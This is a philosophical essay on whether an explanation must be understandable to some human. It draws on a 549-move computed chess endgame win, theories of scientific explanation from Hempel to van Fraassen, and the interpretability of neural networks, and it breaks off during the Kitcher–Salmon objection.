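# Must an explanation be understandable to some human?

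## What the question asks

To explain something is to answer a question about why it is so. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. If the tides are the explanandum, the moon's gravity is most of the explanans. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to be understandable. On an objective account, the moon explains the tides even if nobody has worked this out or exists to do so. On an audience-relative account, nothing counts as an explanation unless it can make sense to someone. The disagreement rarely matters in practice, because somebody could follow nearly every explanation people have offered one another. It matters when a correct account exists that nobody can follow, and chess provides an unusually clear example.

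### A win in 549 moves

In one chess endgame position, White has a king, a queen and a pawn against Black's king, rook, bishop and knight. White moves first and can force checkmate whatever Black does, but it takes 549 moves against the best defence. Researchers at Moscow State University found the position in 2012 in a computed table of endgames. Haworth (2013) describes the winning line in *Chess endgame news*. On move 6 the pawn reaches the last rank and becomes a knight, where almost any player would want a queen. For the next 503 moves, White's queen and knight play against Black's rook, bishop and knight, with no captures until White trades the knight for the rook on move 509. White captures the black knight on move 539 and gives checkmate ten moves later.

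This win comes from an endgame table, not from a person's analysis of the position. Programmers build the table backwards. They list every possible position with the given pieces and mark the ones where Black is checkmated. Next they mark the positions from which White can reach one of those in a single move, then the positions where every black move leads to a marked position. They repeat these two steps until no new positions turn up. The procedure ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so White could not force this win in a tournament, but the win is still forced under the rules for how the pieces move.

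Anyone with enough storage can check it (ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) puts the Moscow tables at around 140 terabytes). If an entry reads "mate in 300, White to move", some white move must lead to an entry where Black loses in 299, and no white move may lead to a quicker loss. A similar condition applies when Black is to move. If these conditions hold everywhere and the final mates are mates, the recorded wins are right. There is also some outside support. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a 517-move win with queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight, the same material as in the long middle stretch, though they counted moves to a decisive capture rather than to mate. Haworth reports that the code that verified Konoval's tables was completely independent of the code that generated them.

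Strong players can replay lines like this one but can't follow them. To them, positions a hundred moves apart look equally far from a win. In *White plays and wins in 330 moves*, an entry in his online chess diary, Krabbé (2006) called the play in a win from another endgame "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful" and noted that White's knight stayed on one square for 76 moves. Haworth had his own chess program defend the 549-move position. The program survived long enough for a draw under the fifty-move rule, then lost a knight on move 53 and was mated on move 66. Haworth thought a human was unlikely to last even fifty moves.

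Does the table explain why White wins, or only prove that White does? It might be called a brute-force account, a complete list of cases that establishes a result without any general principle. There is still a decent argument for calling it an explanation. White's win depends on the rules and on what happens in the positions that can follow, and the table sets all of that out, so it is hard to see what more an explanation could contain.

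One answer is that an explanation should carry over to new cases, which the endgame tables do badly. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reported a win of 243 moves, then a record. With seven pieces, the record rose to 549, and people guessed that eight pieces would push it past a thousand. According to ChessBase, when Bourzutschky worked through the eight-piece endings without pawns, the longest win he found took 584 moves. Perfect information about every seven-piece position had not given anyone a principle for predicting the next number even roughly.

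The endgame table is hard to understand even though it has a short description, so its size alone does not explain the difficulty. The rules of chess and the backwards procedure fit in a modest program that regenerates every entry. A person who understands that program knows how the table came about but still has no idea why this position is a win. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take up the idea that understanding some data means having a shorter description from which one could reproduce it. But a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand, so they count as explanations only those compressions that help someone understand.

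Much also depends on what is being explained, because parts of an account can be easy to explain even when people can't understand the whole. "Why does White win?" has no answer that a chess teacher could use, but "Why does White promote to a knight on move 6?" has an ordinary one. Haworth explains in half a sentence that the new knight gives check and so stops Black's bishop from capturing on h8.

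### Three things people call an explanation

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation". In *Dimensions of explanation*, Hochstein (2023) distinguishes three uses of the word that philosophers of science have tended to conflate.

In what philosophers call the ontic sense, an explanation is the cause itself. Sea levels are rising because the planet is warming, and the warming itself explains the rise, not a climate model or a statement about warming. It would explain the rise even if no one had ever noticed either. The ontic account of explanation takes this sense as the basic one. In the representational sense, an explanation is a description, such as a theory, a model or a passage in a textbook, as when people call Darwin's theory a good explanation of the elephant's trunk. In the communicative sense, explaining is something one person does for another. Hochstein quotes the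 philosopher Peter Achinstein, for whom a speaker explains something only if they intend their words to make it understandable, which makes a good explainer much the same as a good teacher.

A description can be good even when telling it to someone fails. A description of natural selection is no worse because a group of toddlers can't follow it. Chess fits the scheme a little awkwardly, since nothing causes a position to be a win in the way that warming causes the sea to rise. Instead of causes, there is a web of mathematical dependence between positions. The table describes that web, but nobody has managed to convey it in a way that someone understands.

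The answer depends on which sense of "explanation" is meant. If an explanation is a cause, it plainly need not be understandable to anyone, because the planet warms whether or not anyone understands why. If it is an act of telling, the answer is close to a trivial yes, at least in the sense that the speaker is trying to make someone understand. The dispute is about explanations as descriptions. Suppose a description correctly states what the explanandum depends on, and so is valid whether or not anyone can follow it. Does it explain anything if no one can?

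Hochstein argues that every scientific explanation has all three sides at once, not that the word has three separate meanings, and that looking at one side in isolation distorts the explanation. One reason he gives is that you can't explain to physicists why water turns to steam by pointing at a boiling pot, although the pot contains every relevant cause. He seems right about that example, but we still need to ask the three questions separately, because an account can do well on one and badly on another, as the endgame table does.

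### Predicting, proving and checking

A person with the table can predict how perfect play will end from any position it covers, without having an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this kind of prediction to an oracle's prophecy. The content of the prophecy gives you no reason to believe it, so you have to rely on something else, such as the oracle's past accuracy. Explanation is also possible without prediction. Darwin's theory accounts for the elephant's trunk, but no naturalist could have used it to predict trunks.

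Proof is closer to explanation and easier to mistake for it. A proof establishes that something is true. Some proofs also show why, and mathematicians value those more, but a proof that checks every case in turn need not. The full tree of play from the 549-move position is a case-by-case proof of this kind.

Checking a proof requires even less. Konoval's verifying program had to apply the rules and compare numbers. Someone who wrote and ran such a program would have excellent grounds for trusting the table, but would know no more than before about why Black is lost. It's easy to mistake "experts have checked it" for "experts understand it", especially when the checking was hard work.

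### Who would have to grasp it

"Understandable to some human" is also less definite than it sounds. To grasp an explanation is to understand it as a whole and to be able to use it on new cases. Whether that is possible depends on what kind of mind is doing the grasping, with what aids and in how much time. Leave those unstated and at least six questions are in play:

1. Can this listener grasp it, now?
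2. Can any living expert?
3. Could some human, after years of training?
4. Could a group, with each member taking a part?
5. Could a human with tools, or with more memory than people have?
6. Could any mind at all?

The answer can often be yes to one of these questions and no to another. A biologist can grasp natural selection even though the toddlers can't. Humans may also be able to learn to understand an explanation that no living expert understands, as happened, again, in chess. Some wins with two knights against a pawn take as many as 115 moves. The endgame theorist Troitsky analysed this ending in depth and André Chéron extended his work; ChessBase notes that the computed tables later confirmed much of what the two had found. Presumably no expert alive before Troitsky could have explained those wins, but he learned to.

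Groups are harder to judge. Suppose fifty specialists divide the 503-move stretch, about ten moves each. Even if each specialist comes to understand the purpose of his own ten moves, none of them can say how the first ten help with the last ten. If grasping the stretch means understanding it as a whole, then no member grasps it, and whether the group does depends on whether a group can understand anything.

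When someone uses a tool, correct play can be mistaken for understanding. A beginner with the table on a laptop will play all 549 moves perfectly and understand none of them. Failure at the board doesn't show much either, because tired players with little time left misplay things they understand. Haworth lists six games from the 2013 World Cup in which leading players reached seven-piece positions and got the wrong result, including three wins that ended as draws. Most of those were rook endings of a kind that masters study for years. A tool would help its user understand if it let them see a pattern and then apply it to cases the tool had not covered.

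The last question on the list rules out almost nothing, because a large enough mind could take in the whole table at a glance. But taking in a table, however quickly, may not be the same as understanding why.

An ungraspable explanation, in the strict sense, would be a valid one that no human could grasp even with training and tools. Nobody has shown that the 549-move win is an example, and someone may yet find the principle behind it. The evidence supports answering no only to the first two questions.

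All six questions are about the audience's abilities, but its purposes could matter too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a system depends on the concepts its audience starts with, what they find easy to understand, and what they want to do with it. An engineer who needs to make a crude adjustment can use a rougher account than one who has to guarantee how the system will behave. The first two factors make explanation ability-relative, and the third makes it interest-relative. A philosopher can accept that explanation is interest-relative without accepting that it is ability-relative. What I want to know may determine which correct answer is relevant to me, but that answer could still be correct even if I couldn't follow it.

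### Concepts that people may lack

The question mattered little when endgame tables were the standard example of a correct account that nobody could follow. It matters more now because of trained neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers do not write down how the network should do its job, but run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The resulting network may predict how proteins fold or play Go better than any person, by methods that no person knew how to program.

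Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out how odd it is that researchers still do not understand how a network does what it does, even though they know every weight, can compute the output for any input, can intervene anywhere inside the network and can repeat an experiment exactly. A biologist would envy that access. The researchers are in much the same position as the chess player with the table. The complete arithmetic from input to output is a correct account of why the network gave its answer, but it is entirely brute force. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for a better account by trying to work out which internal quantities matter and how the network uses them.

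The difficulty may involve more than the amount of arithmetic, because networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. There are tests for whether a network has a concept, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For example, a pattern of activity inside a network represents the property of being written in French if the pattern carries information about whether a text is French, if removing that information makes the network worse at its task, and if an experimenter can alter the pattern so that the network mistakes an English text for a French one.

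To run these tests, however, an experimenter has to be able to sort the examples, such as by saying which texts are French. Nobody could do this for a concept that no person has. Some methods search for recurring patterns without labels. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's activity into simpler components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that using one assumes that concepts are sparse (only a few are active at once) and that they combine by simple addition. If some of a machine's concepts don't fit those assumptions, a researcher could miss them and never know.

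People often picture human concepts and a machine's concepts as two overlapping sets. "French" might be in both, while homesickness is presumably in the human set but not in a chess program's. The machine concepts that humans lack are of two kinds. People could learn some of them, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to teach grandmasters a few from the chess program AlphaZero. Others, if there are any, are alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but cannot be translated into anything humans can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case for interpretability on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that what networks learn when they generalise is human-understandable.

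The 549-move win may defeat people only because it is so long, since every move in it is a legal move by a familiar piece. Or it may involve a concept people lack, a way of seeing those positions that would make the line short to describe and almost obvious. Neither the table nor a network's weights show which is true.

The limit of what humans can understand depends on which of the six questions one is asking. A machine's chess concept that baffles every living grandmaster might be beyond human understanding, but to establish this, someone would have to show that years of training, divided labour and better tools would all fail to make it understandable. It is not clear what such a demonstration would look like.

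## The view that an explanation holds whether or not anyone can follow it

In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) expresses the objective view by saying that some phenomena are so complex that people will never understand or model them, "but they have explanations nonetheless". He expects readers to find this sentence natural, yet it would be close to nonsense if an explanation had to be something that somebody understands. Carl Hempel, who did more than anyone to start the modern debate, also accepted the objective view, but he thought explanations were arguments rather than causes.

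### Hempel's comparison with proof

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel wants a concept of scientific explanation that doesn't depend on the audience. He grants that in one sense explaining is always explaining to somebody, since an account that satisfies one person may baffle another, or answer a question the other never had. Proof is relative in the same way. An argument that satisfies a beginner in geometry may be no proof at all to a mathematician, and the psychologist Jean Piaget studied what children of different ages accept as proof. But mathematicians also have the kind of concept Hempel wants for explanation. They define proof inside a formal theory, and by that definition an argument either proves a theorem or doesn't, whoever reads it.

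Hempel proposed that an explanation is an argument whose premises state at least one law of nature and some particular facts, and whose conclusion describes what is to be explained. If the law is statistical, the premises only make the conclusion probable. Everyday explanations leave most of this out. Hempel mentions a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood directly under the thermostat, warmed it and so shut off the heating. Someone who knows how thermostats work can supply the missing laws, but someone who doesn't may be just as satisfied, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the argument is complete.

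Hempel also wrote that scientific explanation seeks to provide understanding, which looks inconsistent with his claim that an explanation's quality has nothing to do with anyone's abilities. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, thinks the two claims can be reconciled by separating the practical goal of giving understanding to real people from the ideal goal of giving it to ideal scientists. These ideal scientists can tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows and apply the laws to other cases. An explanation is then objectively good if it would make them understand. Hu admits that Hempel never argued this way. If he had, his account would have required a good explanation to be understandable to ideal scientists, but not to any living person.

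The comparison with proof supports an objective account less than it seems to. A valid proof need not show why its conclusion is true, and Hempel's arguments have a similar weakness. Povich (2017) retells the standard counterexample in *Model and World*. You can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and the derivation looks like a good explanation of the shadow. But you can also derive the height of the pole from the shadow and the angle. That argument is just as valid and uses the same laws, yet nobody thinks that a shadow explains the height of a flagpole. Most philosophers concluded that causation, rather than logic, makes the difference between the two derivations.

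### From arguments to the world

Wesley Salmon concluded, more radically, that the explanation is out in the world and the argument only describes it. He gave much of the credit to Alberto Coffa, who had found another problem in Hempel's account: the probability in a statistical explanation depended on what scientists knew at the time, so an event could lose a good explanation when they learned something new. Salmon recalls that Coffa called Hempel's conception "epistemic", because it made explanation a matter of what was to be expected, and reserved "ontic" for accounts on which what matters is getting the objective probabilities right. In a passage that Craver quotes, Salmon says that explanations of nonhuman facts "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

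Peter Railton still treated an explanation as a text, but he didn't require that anyone be able to write it. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), he describes an ideal explanatory text for an event, which would trace the whole network of the event's causes, with the mechanism at every link and a derivation of every law involved. Such a text could be infinitely long. Scientists don't produce these texts and mostly don't try to. Their statements explain an event to the extent that they give correct information about what the ideal text would contain.

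David Lewis gives a simpler version in *Causal Explanation* (1986), where to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash may result from an icy road, a worn tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with its own history, and any truth about these causes or their histories is explanatory information. On Lewis's view, people who complain that they got too little of this information, or that they knew it already, are criticising how the explanation was given.

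If Railton is right, explanations too large for anyone to take in are normal, and people have always managed with fragments of them. That makes an explanation no one can grasp seem much less strange. His view also suggests that a longer explanation is always better, which is hard to believe.

### Why Craver puts communication second

Craver's main example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell uses to signal. He imagines a neuroscience teacher, Jon, lecturing on it. The lecture can go wrong in several ways. Jon might tell his students that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, and they might follow him perfectly and repeat the claim in the exam. He might give an accurate lecture that assumes knowledge they lack, so they can't follow it. Or he might give an excellent lecture to students who aren't paying attention.

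Only the black-hole lecture gives a wrong account, and you have to look at nerve cells to see the error. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane produces the action potential, the cell's electrical pulse. Craver notices that you can't sensibly say "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential", because Jon explains it by teaching and the ions by producing it. Whether Jon's lecture is correct depends on what the ions do, which doesn't depend on Jon. Craver says the same of a textbook model and of the picture in a student's head.

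This is why he treats communication as "downstream". He accepts that many explanatory structures are too complex and too full of distracting detail to communicate directly. Scientists have to simplify, choose diagrams and organise lectures, and he thinks there are interesting questions about how they should. But nobody can tell whether a simplification is good without some idea of what it simplifies.

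He adds that truth alone isn't enough for an explanation. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how easily a neuron's membrane lets ions through at different voltages. The equations were surprisingly accurate but, as both men acknowledged, didn't explain how the membrane did this. That explanation came only when others discovered channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. Prediction isn't enough either. If one neuron drives two others, a model can predict the activity of one of those two from the activity of the other, although neither affects the other. Similarly, you can predict that a ball game is about to start from the singing of the national anthem. That model is easier to follow than the models in neuroscience, but it doesn't explain why the game starts.

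This is a good argument that facts about the world are needed to tell explanations from other things, but it doesn't show that those facts are enough. Craver himself says that people judge explanatory texts "in part" by how accurately they describe the causes. Someone can accept all of his examples and still think an explanation must also be intelligible. To rule that out, a defender of an objective account needs arguments about the audience's role.

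### Arguments for leaving the audience out

The moon raised tides on the earth for billions of years before any creature could wonder about them, and some of those tides left layers in rock. Suppose a geologist works out why the layers in one such rock are spaced as they are. She would say that she had found the explanation, and it would be odd for her to say that the spacing had no explanation until she gave it one. If she found it, it existed before she found it, and for most of that time there was nobody to follow it.

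The word "found" is the weak point. The geologist certainly found a cause, but an opponent will say that the explanation came into being when she described it. Craver relies on the same way of speaking when he says that a goal of science is to discover explanations and that our world contains undiscovered phenomena that have them. He also reports a remark by the philosopher Ken Aizawa that somewhat weakens this point. A follower of Hempel can talk in the same way, because an argument can make an event something to be expected even if nobody ever expects it. So the geologist's way of talking is evidence that explanations don't need an audience, but it is not much evidence that they are causes.

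J. D. Trout gives a different argument in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), based on how bad people are at telling when they have understood something. People usually decide whether an account makes sense by whether they feel they have understood it. According to Trout, that feeling is due in good part to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that you could have predicted it. Both can make a false account feel right, while a true one may not produce the feeling in anybody. Trout concludes that the feeling can't be what makes an account a good explanation, and is weak evidence that the account is one.

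People once thought that emotional stress caused stomach ulcers. This made good sense to them, but the usual cause turned out to be a bacterium. Hempel wrote that "familiarity breeds content, but no insight", a line that Hu quotes. He thought that stories about hidden powers or fate could remove a person's puzzlement without explaining anything.

Trout's argument is convincing against the crudest audience-relative account of explanation, which treats understanding as a feeling. It does not refute the better accounts, whose defenders, such as Henk de Regt, tend to mean by understanding an ability to use a theory. That ability can be tested, and a student who has only the feeling will fail the test.

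The argument from memory goes further because it also applies to abilities. Craver cites work by Mary Hegarty and colleagues on how people reason about machines, which found that even a simple mechanism overwhelms people once it has more than a handful of parts. This is a fact about human brains. Suppose that five kinds of molecule regulate each other in one cell and fifty kinds do so in another, by the same sorts of reaction, and that people can only ever follow what happens in the first. If an explanation must be one that somebody can follow, only the first cell's behaviour has an explanation, even though the molecules in both cells interact in the same way. And if a drug doubled everyone's memory, the second cell's behaviour might gain an explanation without any change in the cell.

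Craver writes, "The explanations exist even if our brains cannot represent them." He thinks it would be strange to model scientific explanation on what one person can hold in mind when scientists already depend on simulations and large databases to deal with complex mechanisms.

This is the best of the arguments, but it isn't conclusive, because a thing can gain or lose some properties without itself changing. A faint star became visible when people built telescopes, but the star stayed the same. An opponent could say that "explains", like "visible", describes a thing's relation to us. The example of the cells shows that human memory doesn't affect what depends on what, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the word "explanation".

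### Are causes explanations at all?

Critics of the ontic account think that it gets much of its appeal from a figure of speech. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, borrow an example from Arthur Collins, who observed that we say "that key opens the door" when we mean that a person can open the door with it. In the same way, "the ice explains the crash" is short for saying that a person could explain the crash by mentioning the ice. On this view, a vet who says that grapes explain a dog's kidney failure means that the grapes caused it and that a person can explain it by mentioning them.

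They also use a test from David-Hillel Ruben. A hurricane kills people, and *The Times* reports it on Tuesday. It is true that the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday caused the deaths, because a cause stays a cause however you describe it. But "the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the deaths" sounds false. Someone who heard only that would have no idea why anyone had died. So explaining, unlike causing, seems to depend on how a person describes the cause. If so, the two can't be the same relation.

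Wright and van Eck's other main complaint is about generality. The usual examples of ontic explanations are particular causes of particular events. Salmon, for instance, imagined a counter that never clicks unless a photon hits it, and said that when it clicks, the photon explains the click. But scientists rarely want to explain a single event. A cardiologist wants to explain heart disease in general, which no single heart can explain. Salmon himself came to agree that scientifically interesting explanations nearly always concern classes of events. Yet classes don't cause anything. The class of hammerings, to use Wright and van Eck's example, doesn't pound nails. They conclude that the ontic account can be about real causes or about what scientists explain, but not both.

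Alisa Bokulich raises a similar objection. She called the ontic conception incoherent in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* (2016). In *Representing and Explaining* (2018), she holds that explanations are produced by an activity that involves representing things, and that what scientists explain in the first instance is a phenomenon as they have conceptualised it within a research programme. On her view, no explanation exists in the world before someone represents it.

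In a short self-published response to Wright and van Eck, Sheredos (2019) maintains that they have no new decisive argument and that the two sides can still be reconciled. The complaint about generality seems the easiest to meet, because Craver's list of things in the world that might explain includes laws, symmetries and statistical relations as well as particular causes. Povich goes further and holds that a model explains if and only if it gives approximately true information about whatever the explanandum depends on, causally or not. Such information lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. A taller flagpole would have cast a longer shadow, but a longer shadow wouldn't have made the pole taller, so the derivation explains in only one direction. Povich's account also suits the chess endgame better than Salmon's does, since nothing causes a position to be a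 win.

Wright and van Eck regard moves of this kind as conceding their point, because a model that gets the world right is a representation. They may well be right, and the hurricane case is hard to answer, but their argument counts only against the ontic account, which is one kind of objective account. Povich points out that Salmon allowed for two formulations, one on which explanations are structures in the world and one on which they are descriptions of those structures. The second is still objective, because a description can be correct even if nobody can follow it, as with the endgame table. Wright and van Eck think that explanations aim at knowledge, but they carefully separate that claim from claims about intelligibility and understanding, which they say often confuse the debate.

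If explanations are representations, those layers of rock had a cause but, strictly, no explanation, because nobody had ever described the cause. A defender of the objective account can accept this and say that a correct description was still possible. Mathematicians similarly say that a theorem has a proof which nobody has found yet. Hempel's comparison is more useful here than Salmon's causes, because it allows explanations to be representations without making them depend on an audience.

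### The peg and the atoms

If an explanation doesn't have to be understandable to anyone, there may be no limit to how much it should include. The causal history of a car crash goes back to the formation of the earth and includes every molecule of the ice on the road. If Lewis is right that all of this is explanatory information, the best explanation would seem to be the entire history, with the worn tyre as one detail among countless others. Perhaps people pick out the tyre only because they can't cope with the rest, in which case what counts as a good explanation does depend on human limits.

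Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) has the classic example. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, goes through a one-inch square hole in a board but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. In principle, a physicist could list the positions and velocities of all the atoms in the peg and the board, and calculate from the laws of physics that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one. The good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is small enough for the square hole and too big for the round one.

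Almost everyone agrees that the geometrical explanation is better than the atomic one. If the reason is that people can follow only the geometrical one, that counts against the objective account, which holds that an explanation's merit doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow it.

Hempel insisted that nobody can explain an event in all its aspects. A complete explanation of the eruption of Vesuvius in the year 79 would have to cover the path of the lava, the temperature at every point in it and the fate of each victim, with no natural place to stop. A person can instead explain a fact that a sentence states, such as that the eruption lasted for a certain number of hours. Different facts about the same event can need different explanations. If a copper rod was heated and stretched at the same time, the heating alone explains why it got longer, but explaining why it grew by a particular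 amount requires both the heating and the stretching. People's interests determine which fact they ask about, so explanation is relative to their interests but not to their abilities.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposes a test for which facts are relevant to a given sentence. You start with a set of true statements about causes and laws from which the explanandum follows, in a way that matches how the causes brought it about. Then you try removing statements or replacing them with vaguer ones. If the explanandum still follows, what you removed made no difference to it and doesn't belong in the explanation. When you can't remove or weaken anything else, the remaining statements describe the difference-makers.

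In Putnam's peg example, the explanandum is that the peg passes through the square hole and not through the round one. This follows from the complete list of the peg's atoms, and it still follows if you delete the exact position of one atom deep inside the peg, or of its neighbour. You can't delete all the atoms, because then nothing would keep the peg in shape, but you can replace the entire list with the statement that the peg is a rigid cube of a certain size. It then no longer matters whether the peg is wood or steel. The exact size is unnecessary too. A cube fits through the square hole if its side is less than an inch, and it sticks in the round hole if the diagonal of its face is more than an inch, which happens when the side is longer than about 0.71 inches. So "fifteen-sixteenths of an inch" can be replaced with "between 0.71 inches and one inch". If you weaken that any further,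 the explanandum no longer follows.

Putnam's explanation remains after the test, and no step of the test depends on what people find easy. A mind that could hold every atom of the peg in view would get the same result as a carpenter. The atoms would return to the explanation if that mind asked a question whose answer depends on them, such as exactly where the peg's corners first touch the rim.

Strevens's test has its own difficulty, because the statements about the peg could be weakened further by adding an irrelevant alternative, such as that either the peg is too wide for the round hole or a magnet is holding it back. They would still entail that the peg doesn't go through the round hole, but the explanation would be worse. Strevens blocks this by requiring that all the situations a model covers be causally similar, so one model can't cover both wide pegs and magnets. A sceptic can ask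 whether the world alone settles what counts as similar, or whether it depends partly on how humans habitually classify things. That question is serious, but much narrower than whether anyone can follow the resulting explanation.

The peg example may be too encouraging, since Strevens's test doesn't guarantee a short explanation. He designed it for causes, but one can try the same kind of pruning on the endgame with the 549-move win. To show that White can force mate, you need one good move for White in each position and every possible reply by Black, so you can leave out most of White's other moves. To show that the win takes as many as 549 moves, you have to put those moves back to rule out a quicker win. In either case, an enormous number of positions remain. A principle behind the win, if there is one, might replace a great many of them, as "rigid cube" replaced the atoms. Otherwise,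 the result depends on all of them.

### An explanation that nobody can use

Defenders of an objective account hold that an explanation no human can grasp exists in the same sense as any other explanation, and that it is complete if it leaves out nothing that makes a difference to what is being explained. They regard our inability to grasp it as a fact about human psychology.

If Railton and Lewis are right, people could still learn true fragments of an explanation that no human can follow, as Haworth's readers do when they learn why White promotes to a knight on move 6. Craver allows that a model can reveal a truth about a mechanism by making false assumptions about the rest, such as treating a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder, so a simplified model might convey part of an explanation that is too complex to convey whole. But by definition, nobody could combine the parts and see why the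 explanandum holds. On Hu's reading of Hempel, such an explanation could achieve the ideal goal, because ideal scientists would understand it, and fail completely at the practical one.

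## The view that an explanation must make sense to someone

Suppose a bridge falls down, and an engineer and an insurer both ask why. The engineer wants to know which joint failed first, while the insurer wants to know whether anyone skipped an inspection, so they need different answers. The insurer may also be unable to follow the engineer's answer because it involves too much mathematics. Explanation could therefore depend on what people want to know, as interest-relative accounts hold, or on what they can follow, as ability-relative accounts hold.

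Philosophers have tended to treat both interest-relativity and ability-relativity as part of the "pragmatics" of explanation, which makes it easy to confuse arguments for one with arguments for the other. Defenders of an objective account can accept a good deal of interest-relativity, as Hempel did, but not ability-relativity.

### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, set out the best-known interest-relative account. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Calling a piece of information an explanation relates it to a question, just as calling a woman a daughter relates her to a parent.

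The same words can be used to ask different why-questions. Van Fraassen thinks three things settle which one a person is asking. The topic is the fact the person wants explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, so the person is asking why this happened rather than one of the others. The relevance relation is the kind of reason the person wants. If someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped, they may want the events that led to the warping, such as moisture getting into a switch. They may already know those and want the standing conditions, such as a strong magnetic field. Or they may think, perhaps wrongly, that the warping serves some purpose in the station and want to know what it is.

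In another of van Fraassen's examples, two people could both ask "Why did Adam eat the apple?" and mean different questions. The topic of both questions is that Adam ate the apple. One person may wonder why he ate the apple rather than the pear, so the contrast class has two members, that he ate the apple and that he ate the pear. If this person wants to know what led up to the choice, a good answer is that Eve offered him an apple. The other person may wonder why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, and is probably after a motive. Eve's offer doesn't explain this, because Adam would have had the same offer if he had refused. A better answer might be that he wanted to please her.

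Van Fraassen writes a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the way R requires. The word "because" signals only this relevance, not some further link in nature.

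The theory also covers questions that people should reject. A why-question arises only if the assumptions shared in the conversation imply that its topic is true and the alternatives are false, and don't rule out every relevant answer. For example, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if both have it.

### Does anyone have to follow the answer?

Van Fraassen was less sure of his account of what makes one answer better than another. He suggested three tests, all of which use the theories and facts that people accept in the context. The first is how likely the answer is to be true. The second is how far it favours the topic over the alternatives. An answer does best on this second test if, together with a suitable part of the accepted background, it implies the topic and rules out the rest. But it can do well even if it makes the topic less likely. Suppose that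 a thousand outcomes are possible and ten of them, including the actual one, have a probability of 9.9 per cent each. An answer might lower the probability of the actual outcome to 9 per cent but still favour it, by spreading the remaining probability so thinly that every other outcome is far less likely.

The third test is how the answer compares with others. Van Fraassen takes an example from Nancy Cartwright about a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men. Janet applied to history and was rejected. Her choice of department is a better answer than her sex, though her sex may seem to be part of the reason. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and the overall gap arises because women tend to apply to departments that reject more applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances.

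None of these tests requires that anyone be able to follow the answer. Suppose a biologist asks why the cell in which fifty kinds of molecule regulate each other, too many for anyone to keep track of, divided rather than died, and wants to know the chemical events that led up to the division. A full list of the reactions and their rates might be true, and together with accepted chemistry it might imply that the cell would divide. Because one statement can imply another even if nobody can trace the steps, the list would then get the highest marks on van Fraassen's second test, although the biologist couldn't follow it.

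The biologist could ask for an answer short enough to follow. Van Fraassen lets people build quite strong demands into the relevance relation, such as a demand for a motive strong enough to account for murder, so perhaps they can build in this one. But then the answer would have to be easy to follow only because the biologist asked for that, and someone with a different question could accept an answer that isn't.

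Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, reads van Fraassen in much the same way. She takes his account to be mainly about relations in the world, with the audience helping to determine which of them is explanatory. Salmon quotes an older definition that goes further. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite called an explanation an answer to a why-question "which gives some intellectual satisfaction". This makes the audience's reaction part of what an explanation is, which van Fraassen does not do.

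An explanation can be relative to someone's interests without being only a matter of opinion. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of the same book, van Fraassen calls the word "explains" radically context-dependent. He also discusses the sentence "I am happy", which nobody can call true or false without knowing who is speaking and when. Once the speaker and time are fixed, its truth depends on whether the speaker is happy, not on whether the listeners believe it. Similarly, once the question about Adam is fixed, whether Eve offered him an apple is a matter of fact.

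### Kennedy and the stars

If context decides what is relevant, though, it may seem that anything could be relevant. Van Fraassen had used the freedom that context gives him to deal with cases like the flagpole and its shadow. In his story, a chevalier's tower casts a long shadow over his terrace at tea time. The chevalier says he built it in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A maid says he had killed a woman he loved and vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. If the maid is right, van Fraassen thinks, the shadow explains the tower's height. An opponent can answer that the vow explains the height, and that the vow came before the tower and the shadow.

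Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that the theory puts no limit on the relevance relation. Lloyd and Anderson set out the argument and reply to it in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993). If a relevance relation can be any relation, we can pick any two truths, such as the height of a mountain and the price of eggs, and choose a relation that holds only between them. If someone then asks about the price of eggs with that relation in mind, the height of the mountain is the only explanation.

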